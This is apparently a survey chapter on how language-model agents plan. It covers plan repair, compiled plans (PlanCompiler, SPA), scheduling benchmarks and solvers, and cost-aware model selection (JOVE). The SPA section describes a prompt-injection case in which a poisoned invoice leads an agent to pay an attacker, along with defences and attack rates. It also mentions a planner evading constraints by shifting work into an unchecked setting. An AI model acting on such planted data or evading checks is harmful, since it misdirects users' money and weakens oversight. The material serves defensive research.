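A competition in late 2025 gives some outside evidence on whether repairing plans improves results. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning track in which every team used the same language model, Llama 3 70B, and the same executor. Teams could change only the prompt and the code that handled the plan. Each entry was tested on 11 public requests and, if selected, on 11 hidden ones.

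| Approach | Public requests solved | Hidden requests solved |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the starter template | 8 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| Corrects agent names, cleans up dependencies, limits plan length | 8 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| Has a reviewer criticise the plan, then rewrites it | 8 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| Adds long worked examples and cleans up malformed output | 8 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

The second approach is close to DynAMO's defaults, and it did no better than the template. Eleven requests are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the entries also differed in ways other than how they repaired plans. But if malformed plans had been a major cause of failure, repairing them should have solved at least one or two more requests.

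The hardest requests failed for other reasons. In both the public and hidden sets, the three hardest requests involved work orders, such as grouping several years of repairs to one chiller into larger jobs. Across hundreds of runs, the systems almost never completed any of these six requests, and they made things up in at least 73% of attempts at each one. The agents often had to count and combine years of maintenance records, which they can get wrong even when every step of the plan is correct.

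## PlanCompiler and SPA: treating the plan as a small program

In the AssetOpsBench systems, language models also carry out the steps of the plan. PlanCompiler and SPA, both from 2026, rely less on models once the plan exists. The planner picks operations with declared inputs from a fixed list and fills in their settings. Ordinary software then checks the plan and runs it without calling the planner to choose the next step.

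PlanCompiler treats the plan as a small program to make data-processing jobs more reliable. SPA does so for security, because text from a website or email can't change a plan that the planner has already finished.

### From a JSON plan to Python

PlanCompiler's registry contains 25 operations, such as reading a CSV file (a table saved as plain text), filtering rows and querying a database. Each entry gives the type of data the operation accepts, the type it produces and the settings it requires. The planner, GPT-4o mini, receives the registry and a task and writes one plan. To store employees who earn more than 40,000 in a database and then export them, the plan would look roughly like this:

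```json
{"nodes": [
  {"id": "read",   "type": "CSVParser",
   "params": {"file_path": "employees.csv"}},
  {"id": "filter", "type": "DataFilter",
   "params": {"condition": "salary > 40000"}},
  {"id": "store",  "type": "SQLiteConnector",
   "params": {"db_path": "out.db", "table_name": "employees"}},
  {"id": "query",  "type": "QueryEngine",
   "params": {"query": "SELECT * FROM employees"}},
  {"id": "save",   "type": "CSVExporter",
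   "params": {"output_path": "output.csv"}}],
 "edges": [
  {"from": "read",  "to": "filter"}, {"from": "filter", "to": "store"},
  {"from": "store", "to": "query"},  {"from": "query",  "to": "save"}]}
```

The software turns this into a program in three stages:

1. Normalisation tidies the plan. In the reported tests, it replaced a malformed or incomplete list of edges with a simple chain, in which each operation feeds the next.
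2. Validation applies seven checks. Every operation must be in the registry, every edge must join operations in the plan, and the data types at its two ends must match. The plan can't contain a loop or an unconnected operation. No operation may have more inputs than it accepts or lack a required setting.
3. Compilation sorts the operations, copies in ready-made Python code for each one, and adds the lines that pass each output to the next operation.

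If any check fails, nothing runs. In the example, an edge from `store` straight to `save` would fail, because `store` produces a database connection and `save` accepts only a table.

The validator checks that settings are present but not that they are right, so a condition of `salary < 40000` would pass even if the task called for a different one. An earlier version of PlanCompiler made the sort direction optional, and some plans silently sorted the wrong way. The direction is now required, so the validator rejects a plan that omits it but still accepts one that gives the wrong direction.

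### Results on 300 tasks

In the comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Python directly from the same task descriptions, without a registry. Each system attempted each task three times. A task counted as solved only if all three attempts produced the required output, such as a file with the right columns and number of rows.

| Tasks (50 of each) | PlanCompiler | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
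|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 operations | 100% | 76% | 60% |
| 5–8 operations | 100% | 72% | 46% |
| 8–10 operations | 88% | 68% | 54% |
| 10 or more operations | 96% | 76% | 72% |
| Missing values, data types and counts | 88% | 40% | 52% |
| Storing data in a database and reading it back | 84% | 72% | 90% |
| All 300 | 92.7% | 67.3% | 62.3% |

A naming rule accounts for about 10 points of PlanCompiler's 25-point lead over GPT-4.1. Tasks that involved counting required an output column called `count`, the name the registry's counting operation always uses. About 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures came from calling the column something else, such as `total`. PlanCompiler failed 13 tasks for a similar reason. If the benchmark had accepted any name, PlanCompiler would have scored about 97% and GPT-4.1 about 82%. The exact name does matter, though, if another program has to read the file.

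PlanCompiler's 13 naming failures occurred because the planner did the counting inside the database query, the one setting where it could write almost anything. *Deterministic Compilation for Structured LLM Workflows*, the developer's project page, calls this "constraint evasion" and argues that models will move work into whatever part of a plan is unconstrained. Thirteen failures by one small model are weak evidence for a general rule. Many programmers would also count inside the query, so the planner may just have followed common practice.

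In the other nine failed tasks, the validator rejected plans that confused a database connection with a file or a table. Only 12 of the 27 attempts at these tasks failed, so asking the planner again would probably have solved most of them, but PlanCompiler doesn't retry. These figures also show that its output can vary from run to run, because planning isn't deterministic, even though compilation is.

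Planning all 300 tasks with PlanCompiler cost $0.36, compared with $2.14 for GPT-4.1's code and $18.39 for Claude's. The saving over GPT-4.1 comes entirely from using a cheaper model. PlanCompiler used about four times as many tokens per task, mainly because its prompt includes the whole registry. Being able to use a small model is an advantage, but the experiment can't show how much of the success is due to the registry. Measuring that would require having GPT-4o mini write code directly, or GPT-4.1 write plans.

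### Did the model get the dependencies right?

The results don't show how often GPT-4o mini wrote correct edges, because the software replaces a faulty list of edges with a chain that follows the order in which the model listed the operations. Every task in the benchmark was a single sequence of operations, so a model that listed them in the right order could leave out the edges and still succeed. The 92.7% shows that GPT-4o mini usually chose suitable operations, settings and order. The benchmark's metrics don't include how often the software replaced the edges.

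The replacement also makes it hard to judge the validator. Four of the seven checks can never fail on a chain, because a chain can't contain a loop, an unconnected operation, an edge to a missing operation or an operation with too many inputs. All nine rejected tasks failed the type check. The planner may never have made the other mistakes, or normalisation may have removed them before the validator ran.

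The method wouldn't work for plans with branches. In the data-and-images plan, a chain would feed the downloaded dataset into the image download, which doesn't need it. PlanCompiler couldn't run the correct version of that plan either, even with suitable operations, because the report needs two inputs. The registry includes an operation for joining two tables, but the tested version of the software can't execute it.

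### SPA's plans

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a version aimed at agents that keep data between requests. On Monday, a user asks the agent to fetch an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The attacker doesn't need to change the plan, because the agent will send the money to the attacker's account even if it follows the correct steps.

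SPA calls its planner once per request, before any tool runs. The plan is JSON with six kinds of step:

- `retrieve` loads a stored result.
- `tool` calls a tool.
- `q-llm` has a "quarantined" language model, which has no tools, turn text into structured data.
- `display` shows something to the user.
- `condition` chooses between two branches.
- `loop` repeats some steps for each item in a collection.

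Leaving out descriptions and output formats, Tuesday's plan might be:

```json
{"steps": [
  {"type": "retrieve", "artifact_id": "invoice_1", "output": "invoice"},
  {"type": "q-llm", "inputs": {"var": "invoice"},
   "prompt": "Find the account number and amount.", "output": "payment"},
  {"type": "tool", "tool_name": "send_money", "output": "receipt",
   "inputs": {
     "recipient": {"attr": {"var": "payment", "path": ["account"]}},
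     "amount":    {"attr": {"var": "payment", "path": ["amount"]}}}}
]}
```

The planner receives the type of `invoice_1` (an invoice) and the names of its fields, but never its contents. Inputs can only be fixed values or references to earlier results, with no arithmetic or text templates, so a program can read every data flow directly from the plan.

A well-formed plan has all its required fields. Each variable gets a value only once along any path, and before any step uses it. Only `retrieve` steps may refer to stored results, conditions may use only comparisons from a short list, and steps after a branch or loop can't use variables created inside it.

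If the plan breaks a rule or a tool fails, SPA ends the request. Unlike SPIN, it never returns the error to the planner. This prevents the planner from revising an unsafe plan until it happens to pass. But stopping doesn't undo steps that have already run, and SPA checks a tool's inputs against its schema only when it calls the tool. A plan could therefore make a payment and then stop before recording it.

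### Checking where information may go

Each value has two labels, one for how confidential it is ($C$) and one for how trustworthy it is ($I$, for integrity). A value $v_s$ may flow to a destination $v_d$ only if

$$C(v_s) \sqsubseteq_C C(v_d) \quad \text{and} \quad I(v_d) \sqsubseteq_I I(v_s).$$

The first condition requires the destination to be cleared for information as confidential as $v_s$. The second requires $v_s$ to meet the destination's minimum level of trustworthiness. A value made from several others is as confidential as the most confidential of them and only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy.

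In the invoice plan, the invoice came from outside, so it is labeled untrusted and keeps that label in storage. The account number that the quarantined model extracts from it is untrusted too. If `send_money` requires trusted inputs, SPA rejects the plan before any step runs. A step also counts as untrusted if an untrusted value determines whether it runs, even if all its inputs are trusted.

Values that the planner writes into the plan have the same label as the user's request, so an invented account number would pass the check. This is an argument for not returning errors, because a planner that kept getting rejections might eventually invent one. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, 2026) also checks an agent's plan before any tool runs, but it returns an example of how the plan could break a rule so that the agent can repair it.

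### How secure and useful SPA was

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool outputs. They also split the tasks into series of requests, so that later requests would need stored results. Each system faced 949 attacks. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, then the share of attacks that succeeded.

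| Version of SPA | Single requests | Series of requests |
|---|---|---|
| No flow checks | 53.0% / 0.4% | 62.5% / 0.3% |
| Flow checks | 29.0% / 0.0% | 35.3% / 0.2% |
| Tool descriptions hidden, no flow checks | 14.1% / 0.0% | 12.6% / 0.0% |
| Tool descriptions hidden, flow checks | 6.7% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 0.0% |

On single requests, the flow checks stopped the only four attacks that had succeeded, three unauthorised transfers and a password change. They also rejected about 53% of plans and almost halved the number of completed tasks. Many ordinary jobs, such as paying an invoice, require an agent to act on outside information. The completion figures are also somewhat inflated, because five banking tasks can count as complete when the agent does nothing.

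The flow checks may be more worthwhile than these results suggest, because the attacks didn't test them well. Most of the attacks planted instructions, which don't affect a finished plan anyway, and few planted false data like the account number on the invoice. The drawbacks of the checks are therefore much clearer than their benefits. It is also unclear how much security comes from planning first, because Girrens and Wang didn't run the same attacks on an ordinary agent.

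The planner worked almost as well when it couldn't see stored contents. Without flow checks, it retrieved a suitable stored result in 95.4% of the cases where one existed, and letting it see the contents raised completion only from 62.5% to 65.9%. Hiding the tools' descriptions, in case one was malicious, worked badly because the planner had to use imagined tools, and in about three-quarters of runs the software couldn't match them to real ones.

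Girrens and Wang suggest labeling individual fields separately and providing a way to raise a value's trust after an explicit check. For example, the payment could go ahead once the user confirms the account number.

### Other checks before execution

SPA's rule about branches avoids a problem that other systems have to detect. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) gives the example of a medical procedure that retrieves a patient's record only if the risk score is high, but may need the record later for every patient. The paper's compiler checks for such gaps where branches rejoin. In SPA, the planner would have to retrieve the record before the branch.

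*Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks that every tool call's precondition holds, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible run obeys the security rules. These checks cover more than SPA's, but somebody has to write down what each tool requires and guarantees, much as in PDDL.

Wei proposes four checks in addition to loop detection:

- Every step must be reachable from a first step and lead to a last one.
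- A step that needs only one of several alternatives to succeed must have at least two to choose from.
- Every step must have at least one rule for testing its output.
- Steps with serious side effects, such as deleting data, can't run speculatively in parallel.

The reachability check is redundant because, in a plan without loops, following dependencies backwards from any step always leads to a first step, and following them forwards always leads to a last one. Even an unconnected step passes, because it is both first and last, so PlanCompiler's rule against unconnected operations is more useful.

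The side-effect check is more valuable because a plan with correct dependencies can still do something irreversible that turns out to be unnecessary. But it depends on each step being labelled correctly. Wei's main example tries two alternative code patches at once, which seems to break the rule if changing code counts as a serious side effect. Wei has tested none of these checks.

### Tasks that don't fit

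A registry limits what a system can do. PlanCompiler has no operation for sending email, so none of its plans can send any. Developers can add operations, but each needs reliable code and makes the planner's prompt longer. This effort is easier to justify for recurring jobs. In *Compiled AI* (2026), for instance, a model writes the code for a workflow once, and the system tests it and reuses it for every transaction.

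*TraceCompiler* (2026) describes software that builds workflows from records of an agent's past work. It uses a workflow only when a new request closely resembles it, and sends other requests to a more flexible general agent. The threshold is deliberately cautious because a false match could make the software run the wrong procedure and move money, while a missed match only leads to an ordinary agent run. The paper doesn't test how accurately the software matches requests.

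Plans that must change are a harder problem. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls an outdated web service. A fixed plan may repeat the failing call, whereas a useful agent would read the new documentation and change it. A planner could sometimes prepare a branch for this in advance, but in SPA a failed tool call ends the request before any later branch can run. SPA also can't express "keep fixing the code until the tests pass", because its loops only go through the items in a collection, though the planner could write out a fixed number of attempts as nested conditions.

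*ActGuard* (2026) describes a defence that checks an agent's tool choices step by step instead of requiring a complete plan. At each step, the agent predicts which tools it might use next, and the system compares the agent's actual choice with that prediction. The system doesn't automatically block unexpected tools, so the agent can still respond to new information, but nothing checks the whole job before it starts.

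## REALM-Bench: planning with durations, limited capacity and disruptions

PlanCompiler and SPA don't check whether a job fits within its limits on time and equipment. A plan with correct dependencies can still exceed those limits, as the one-GPU version of the data-and-images job showed, so it also needs suitable start times. A language model can choose these directly, or it can describe the job to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of rules.

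Geng and Chang (2025), in *REALM-Bench*, collected planning problems with durations, capacity limits and unexpected events. Earlier benchmarks had tested parts of this.

### Overlapping steps and waiting times

Lin, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) built AsyncHow, a set of about 1,600 everyday tasks, for *Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning*. Each question lists steps with their durations and order, and the model must find the shortest completion time with unlimited resources. The answer is the length of the critical path, which is 50 minutes for the data-and-images job. GPT-4 did poorly without worked examples. Having it write out the dependency graph first helped, but accuracy still fell sharply on more complex tasks.

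In *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025), an agent prepares meals in a simulated kitchen. Some tasks include waiting times, which the agent should use for other steps, such as chopping vegetables while something boils. With GPT-4o choosing one action at a time, the agent completed 47% of the tasks without waiting times and 11% of those with them.

Neither result is much evidence about current models, and AsyncHow leaves out capacity. In *R-ConstraintBench*, Jain and Wetter (2025) gradually added constraints to project-scheduling problems. Strong models were nearly perfect when the only constraints were dependencies, but their schedules mostly failed once the problems combined equipment downtime, time windows and steps that couldn't overlap.

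### From campus tours to data centres

The simplest of REALM-Bench's original eleven scenarios is a campus tour for one group. Others involve driving passengers to an airport, collecting wedding guests, and cooking Thanksgiving dinner while relatives arrive on different flights. Some of these are repeated with a disruption added, such as a closed road or a delayed flight. In the largest scenario, a company has 15 months to build a data centre. The planner must order GPUs from two suppliers and schedule the installation of power and cooling before networking. Earthquakes and typhoons may delay shipments.

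The data-centre scenario has no definite right answer, because one passage of its description gives the target as one million GPUs and another gives it as 100,000. The description also gives two different prices for speeding up construction.

Geng and Chang propose scoring the initial plan, coordination of parallel work, adaptation to disruptions, handling of resource conflicts, and constraint satisfaction. They describe each in a phrase, without a formula, so two people could score the same plan differently.

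In the August 2025 version, Geng and Chang list 14 problems, apparently because four tiers of job-shop scheduling replaced a problem about forecasting share prices. In a job shop, each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a set time. A machine can do only one operation at a time. The usual aim is to minimise the makespan, the time from the start of the first operation to the end of the last.

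The job-shop part of *REALM-Bench* has 418 instances in JSON, and half of them include disruptions such as machine breakdowns. An operation looks like this:

```json
{"operation": 1, "machine": 19, "processing_time": 64}
```

The file lists each job's operations in order, so it contains everything a solver needs, namely the dependencies, durations and equipment. The largest instances have 200 jobs and 50 machines, which means 10,000 start times if every job visits every machine once.

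### Two groups and one lab

In the second campus scenario, two groups tour the same buildings. Here is a version with three of the ten buildings, using walking times from the single-group scenario:

```json
{"groups": {"g1": 15, "g2": 20},
 "places": {"centre":  {"capacity": 40},
            "library": {"capacity": 30, "opens": "10:00"},
            "lab":     {"capacity": 25, "opens": "09:00", "closes": "16:00"}},
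 "visit_minutes": 30,
 "walk_minutes": {"centre-library": 10, "centre-lab": 15, "library-lab": 10}}
```

Both groups start at the student centre at 9:30, spend half an hour there, and must finish there. Group 1 visits the lab from 10:15 to 10:45 and the library from 10:55 to 11:25, and returns to the centre at 11:35. The table shows three options for group 2.

| Group 2's route | Lab | Library | Back at centre | Result |
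|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as group 1 | 10:15–10:45 | 10:55–11:25 | 11:35 | Both rooms too full |
| Same, but waits for the lab | 10:45–11:15 | 11:25–11:55 | 12:05 | Feasible |
| Library first | 10:50–11:20 | 10:10–10:40 | 11:35 | Feasible and fastest |

In the first schedule, each group's timetable is fine on its own, and the error appears only when a validator adds up the people in each room. The lab would have 35 people but a capacity of 25. Waiting fixes this but adds half an hour, while reversing the route fixes it with no added time. A validator that checks only capacity would accept either fix.

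Language models often stop at a feasible plan when a better one exists. In the first ride-sharing scenario, three cars that hold two passengers each are available to take four people to the airport. Geng and Chang found that the plans from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 used all three cars and covered 123 km, when two cars could do it in 87 km. In *ALAS*, Chang and Geng (2025) ran a similar test ten times per method. Every plan met the deadlines, but the models' plans averaged 118.9 km, compared with 95.1 km for ALAS, a system that divides the work among several model-based agents and checks the result.

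### Model-written schedules in 2026

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) ran a much larger test on 13 models released up to April 2026. A program turned 1,132 problems from standard scheduling collections into English with varied wording. The models had to return only a schedule, without written reasoning, tools or code. A verifier then checked each schedule against every hard constraint.

The table gives the share of schedules that were feasible for three kinds of problem. In the project problems, steps draw on the same limited resources. The last column covers projects in which each step can be done in several ways, for example quickly with more staff or slowly with fewer.

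| Model | Job shop | Projects, one way per step | Projects, several ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% | 22.0% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 9.5% | 12.8% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 45.8% | 1.8% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Average of all 13 | 14.5% | 3.5% | 17.5% |

These scores are surprisingly low, because the problems have no deadline and, in the first two columns, running the steps one at a time is always feasible. The problems in the last column are harder in principle, since some choices can use up a fixed budget, but they are also smaller, with at most 32 activities compared with up to 122 in the other columns.

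One published job-shop example has ten film scenes, each with five operations. Running all 50 operations one at a time would be feasible but take 2,507 hours, while the best known schedule takes 590. The optimality gap, the percentage by which a schedule exceeds the best known one, would be 325%. GPT-5.5's feasible answers across the whole benchmark, including staff rosters, had a median gap of 10.5% but a mean of 741%, so some were extremely poor.

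GPT-5.4 solved no job-shop problems, while GPT-5.5, released seven weeks later, solved nearly all of them. Sharma and Sharma used default settings, and a likely explanation is that GPT-5.5 did more hidden reasoning by default. They didn't test extended reasoning, so the other models might do much better with it. Stronger models have also come out since.

On 100 projects with only one way to do each step, GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 82% when the descriptions were plain and in the original order, but for only 20% when they used new names, paraphrases and a different order. Ambiguous paraphrases probably didn't cause the drop, because two annotators compared 100 of the benchmark's descriptions with the original data and found no errors. Since GPT-5.5 could schedule most of the projects from the plain descriptions, its failures on the reworded versions probably came from misreading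 them.

### Describing the problem to a solver

The model can state just the tasks and limits and leave the scheduling to software. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) compared three methods on 300 of the same problems, 100 of each kind. In the first, the model wrote the schedule itself; in the second, it wrote Python code for Google's CP-SAT constraint solver; in the third, it described the problem in SDDL, a small scheduling language that a compiler translates for CP-SAT.

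SDDL has seven kinds of statement and no loops or formulas. The lab's limit would look roughly like this:

```
resource("lab", capacity=25)
task("g1_lab", duration=30, demands={"lab": 15})
task("g2_lab", duration=30, demands={"lab": 20})
```

The solver works out from the numbers that the two visits can't overlap, so the model doesn't have to. But SDDL is a simple language and doesn't seem able to express walking times that depend on the order of visits, so the full tour would need a more general one.

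Each pair below gives the share of problems with a feasible schedule, then the median gap among those schedules.

| Model | Writes the schedule | Writes solver code | Writes SDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% / 36.7% | 53.3% / 0.0% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% / 18.3% | 56.7% / 0.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% / 16.7% | 51.7% / 0.0% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 22.0% / 24.5% | 12.0% / 0.0% | not tested |
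| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% / 395.8% | 21.7% / 2.6% | 55.3% / 0.0% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 1.3% / 111.2% | 7.0% / 0.0% | 28.3% / 0.0% |

For GPT-5.5, using the solver made no clear difference to feasibility, but it made the schedules much shorter. Half of GPT-5.5's own feasible schedules were at least 36.7% longer than the best known ones, whereas at least half of the solver's feasible schedules matched the best known length. The comparison isn't exact, because each method's gap covers only the problems for which it produced a feasible schedule. GPT-5.4's 16.7% gap comes from a single schedule.

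Solver code raised feasibility for ten of the 13 models and lowered it for three. SDDL cut the share of Qwen3.5-27B's programs that failed to run from 62.7% to 16.0%, which accounts for much of the model's improvement. With SDDL, Qwen3.5-27B did about as well as the best large models. However, the test suited SDDL, because the language covers exactly these kinds of problem and its designers also built the benchmark.

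The solver can't correct a wrong description of the problem. Only 5% of GPT-5.5's solver runs failed outright, but in about another 42% the result either broke one of the original rules or contained no schedule. Sharma and Sharma caught the broken rules because their verifier checked results against the source data. Checking against the model's own description would have missed them, as in the planetary rover example.

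GPT-5.4's results with solver code also suggest that the main problem is translating the task into code. Its score rose from 0 to 100 out of 100 on job shops, but only from 0 to 13 on projects with one way to do each step. Cohen and colleagues found that exact search programs can solve many projects of this type, so most of the other 87 probably failed because the code misrepresented the project. If a plan already contains correct durations, demands and dependencies in JSON, a program can pass them directly to the solver. Someone still has to supply the durations, and systems such as JOVE have to estimate them.

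Language models can also write the search method. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) applies this approach to large job shops for which nobody has proved which schedule is best. The approach is mainly useful for problems that standard solvers struggle with.

### Replanning after a disruption

Suppose that at 10:30 staff announce that the lab will be closed from 10:45 to 11:15. Group 1 is already in the lab and can finish its visit. Group 2 is in the library and has to wait, so it visits the lab from 11:15 to 11:45 and gets back at 12:00 instead of 11:35. To find this repair, the planner needs both groups' current locations and a record of the visits they have completed. A new schedule based only on the original request might send group 2 to the lab at 10:15, which has already passed.

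Chang and Gerng tested this on the Thanksgiving dinner problem by delaying the father's flight by three hours. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in seven of ten trials. They put the sister in a taxi although she needed a family pickup, collected the grandmother too late, or missed dinner. ALAS, which uses several agents and keeps a record of completed and planned steps, succeeded every time. Both models are old, and a program could give any model the same record in its prompt, so the result is better evidence for keeping a record than for using several agents.

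ALAS tries local repairs first. In one example, five jobs on three machines are scheduled to take 19 time units, but a machine breaks down for three units. Pushing back the affected operations lengthens the schedule to 26 units, while reordering some of the waiting operations cuts it to 22. ALAS also penalizes moving an operation earlier, because workers may have to move half-finished parts around the factory.

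On larger job shops with random breakdowns, ALAS's average gap was 19.8%, lower than the gaps of the simple rules and learned methods it was compared with. Chang and Gerng didn't compare ALAS with rerunning a constraint solver on the remaining work. ALAS also prompts the model to recommend conventional solvers, so the result doesn't measure how well a model writes schedules by itself.

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) compares replanning with local repair for travel plans. A language model combined with Z3, another constraint solver, had the highest success rate when several disruptions occurred at once. For single disruptions, a local repair method did about as well and kept more of the original plan. The better choice therefore depends on how hard the plan is to change, since a flight that someone has paid for is harder to change than a museum visit.

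A repair needs the same checks as the original plan. In *Mnemosyne* (2026), the software must validate each proposed repair before it is accepted. The software, not the model, also determines whether the change would affect something irreversible. If no repair passes within a fixed number of rounds, the system returns to its last saved state. This can restore the records and the schedule, but not the hours a machine has already spent on the wrong job.

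Even a good replanner may be too slow for a factory floor. *Harmonizing Real-Time Constraints and Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) uses simple rules to assign work to machines immediately, while a language model tests and improves those rules in the background. The factory can then respond to a breakdown without waiting for the model's reply, though the first few assignments afterward still follow the old rules.

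## JOVE: assigning models to steps under a budget and a deadline

REALM-Bench gives a processing time for every operation in its job shops, but a plan newly written by a language model usually has no figures for time or cost. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and a US Army laboratory designed *JOVE* (October 2026) to learn these figures from its own past runs. The system uses them to choose which language model runs each step of a plan and which outputs to have another model check.

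### Where the numbers come from

The planner can simply guess, though a schema won't catch a bad guess.

For money, a price list is a better starting point, because providers publish what they charge per token. *Think or Remember* (2026) gives the charge for its model in dollars as

$$C = 10^{-6}\,[\,0.40(P - R) + 0.08R + 1.60\,O\,],$$

where $P$ is the number of tokens sent to the model, $R$ is the number of those that the provider has already processed and stored, and $O$ is the number the model writes. A call with 50,000 input tokens, 40,000 of them stored, and 5,000 output tokens costs about 1.5 cents.

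The list gives only the rates, so someone still has to predict the token counts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared the listed prices of eight reasoning models with their actual costs. In 21.8% of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price cost more, up to 28 times as much. The revised version covers more tasks and puts the share at 32%. Earlier systems for choosing between models nevertheless treated each query's price as known, as *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out.

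Prices are little help in predicting how long a step will take. According to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), companies that host the same open-weight model tend to charge similar prices but differ widely in speed.

The remaining source is measurements of past runs, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use in *On Time, Within Budget* to estimate how many tokens each model will write for a step. They then convert that count into money using the model's listed price and into time using its speed.

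### How well models predict their own time and tokens

Models tend to overestimate how long they will take and underestimate how many tokens they will use.

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how many seconds they would need for 68 short tasks. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times too high, and GPT-4o's were typically 3.6 times too high. The estimates of two small open models did not correlate significantly with the actual times. GPT-5 was also poor at ranking tasks. On 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder was quicker, it picked the slower task only twice.

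Newer models are more accurate but still make large errors. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had three recent models forecast their completion times for 222 longer jobs, such as programming and web research, and then do the jobs. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and most forecasts were too high. Sol's were about three times too high for both short and long jobs, so dividing them by three should remove much of the error.

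Token predictions are biased in the opposite direction. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models inspect each of 500 programming tasks and predict their own token usage. Every model's predictions were mostly too low, and their correlation with actual usage never exceeded 0.39. Predicting usage cost more than twice as much as doing the task with Claude Sonnet 4, but less than 6% as much with GPT-5.2.

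One likely reason for the low guesses is the growing record of work that an agent like ReAct sends back to the model with every call. If the first call has $L$ input tokens and each call adds $g$ more to the record, then $n$ calls use

$$nL + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. With $L$ = 5,000 and $g$ = 2,000, 20 calls use 480,000 tokens and 40 calls use 1.76 million. A model that expects half the calls it will really need underestimates the total by much more than half. Luck matters too, because Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs of the same task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest.

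Asking for a range doesn't solve the problem. In *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models gave upper and lower limits for what they still needed to finish a task, measured in tokens in three test environments and in money, time and warehouse space in the fourth. Even in the best result, the range contained the true figure only 50.2% of the time. Letting the models declare a task impossible was more useful. Stopping at that point saved 28–64% of the tokens on runs that would have failed, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

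Records of past runs are of limited help before a job starts. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, trained a forecasting program on such records and compared it with several other methods, including the model's own prediction. Before the start, the program's average error was 2.2% larger than that of the best alternative in each test. After some of the calls had finished, its error was 27.8% smaller. But its ranges were much better from the beginning. On a set of repeated tasks, ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 82.0%, compared with 52.7% for the model's own ranges. For a budget or deadline, a reliable upper limit is more useful than a slightly better average.

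These studies scored predictions for whole jobs or for the rest of a job. There is little evidence on how well a planner predicts each step. Random errors in separate steps would partly cancel out, but a consistent bias would add up across the plan.

### How JOVE chooses models

JOVE's planner isn't asked for any of these numbers. In the experiments it was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, which split each question into two to five steps. Suppose the question is how many years after the Sydney Opera House the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao opened. Without the fields for the type of task and the prompt text, the plan might be:

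```json
{"tasks": [
  {"id": "t1", "description": "Find the year the Sydney Opera House opened",
   "predecessors": [], "output_format": "year only"},
  {"id": "t2", "description": "Find the year the Guggenheim Bilbao opened",
   "predecessors": [], "output_format": "year only"},
  {"id": "t3", "description": "Subtract the first year from the second",
   "predecessors": ["t1", "t2"], "output_format": "number only"}]}
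```

Before any step runs, JOVE picks a model $a_i$ for each step $i$. It also sets $h_i$ to 1 if it will pay for a check of that step's output and to 0 if it won't. The total cost of the query is

$$C = M^{\text{plan}} + \sum_{i \in N} \left( M_i(a_i) + h_i \tilde{M}_i \right),$$

where $N$ is the set of steps, $M^{\text{plan}}$ is the cost of writing the plan, $M_i(a_i)$ is the cost of running step $i$ with model $a_i$, and $\tilde{M}_i$ is the cost of checking its output. The time the steps take is

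$$L = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{i \in P} D_i(a_i),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of paths from a first step to a last step and $D_i(a_i)$ is how long model $a_i$ takes on step $i$. This is the length of the critical path. The formula assumes that a step starts as soon as its inputs are ready, with no queue for limited equipment. That is reasonable for a handful of calls to online models. Checks add nothing to $L$, because JOVE sends the answer without waiting for them.

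To enforce the deadline, JOVE gives each step a finish time $F_i$ and requires

$$F_i \ge v_i \ \text{ for each first step}, \qquad F_i \ge F_j + v_i \ \text{ if } i \text{ depends on } j, \qquad F_i \le \mu - d^{\text{plan}} \ \text{ for each last step}.$$

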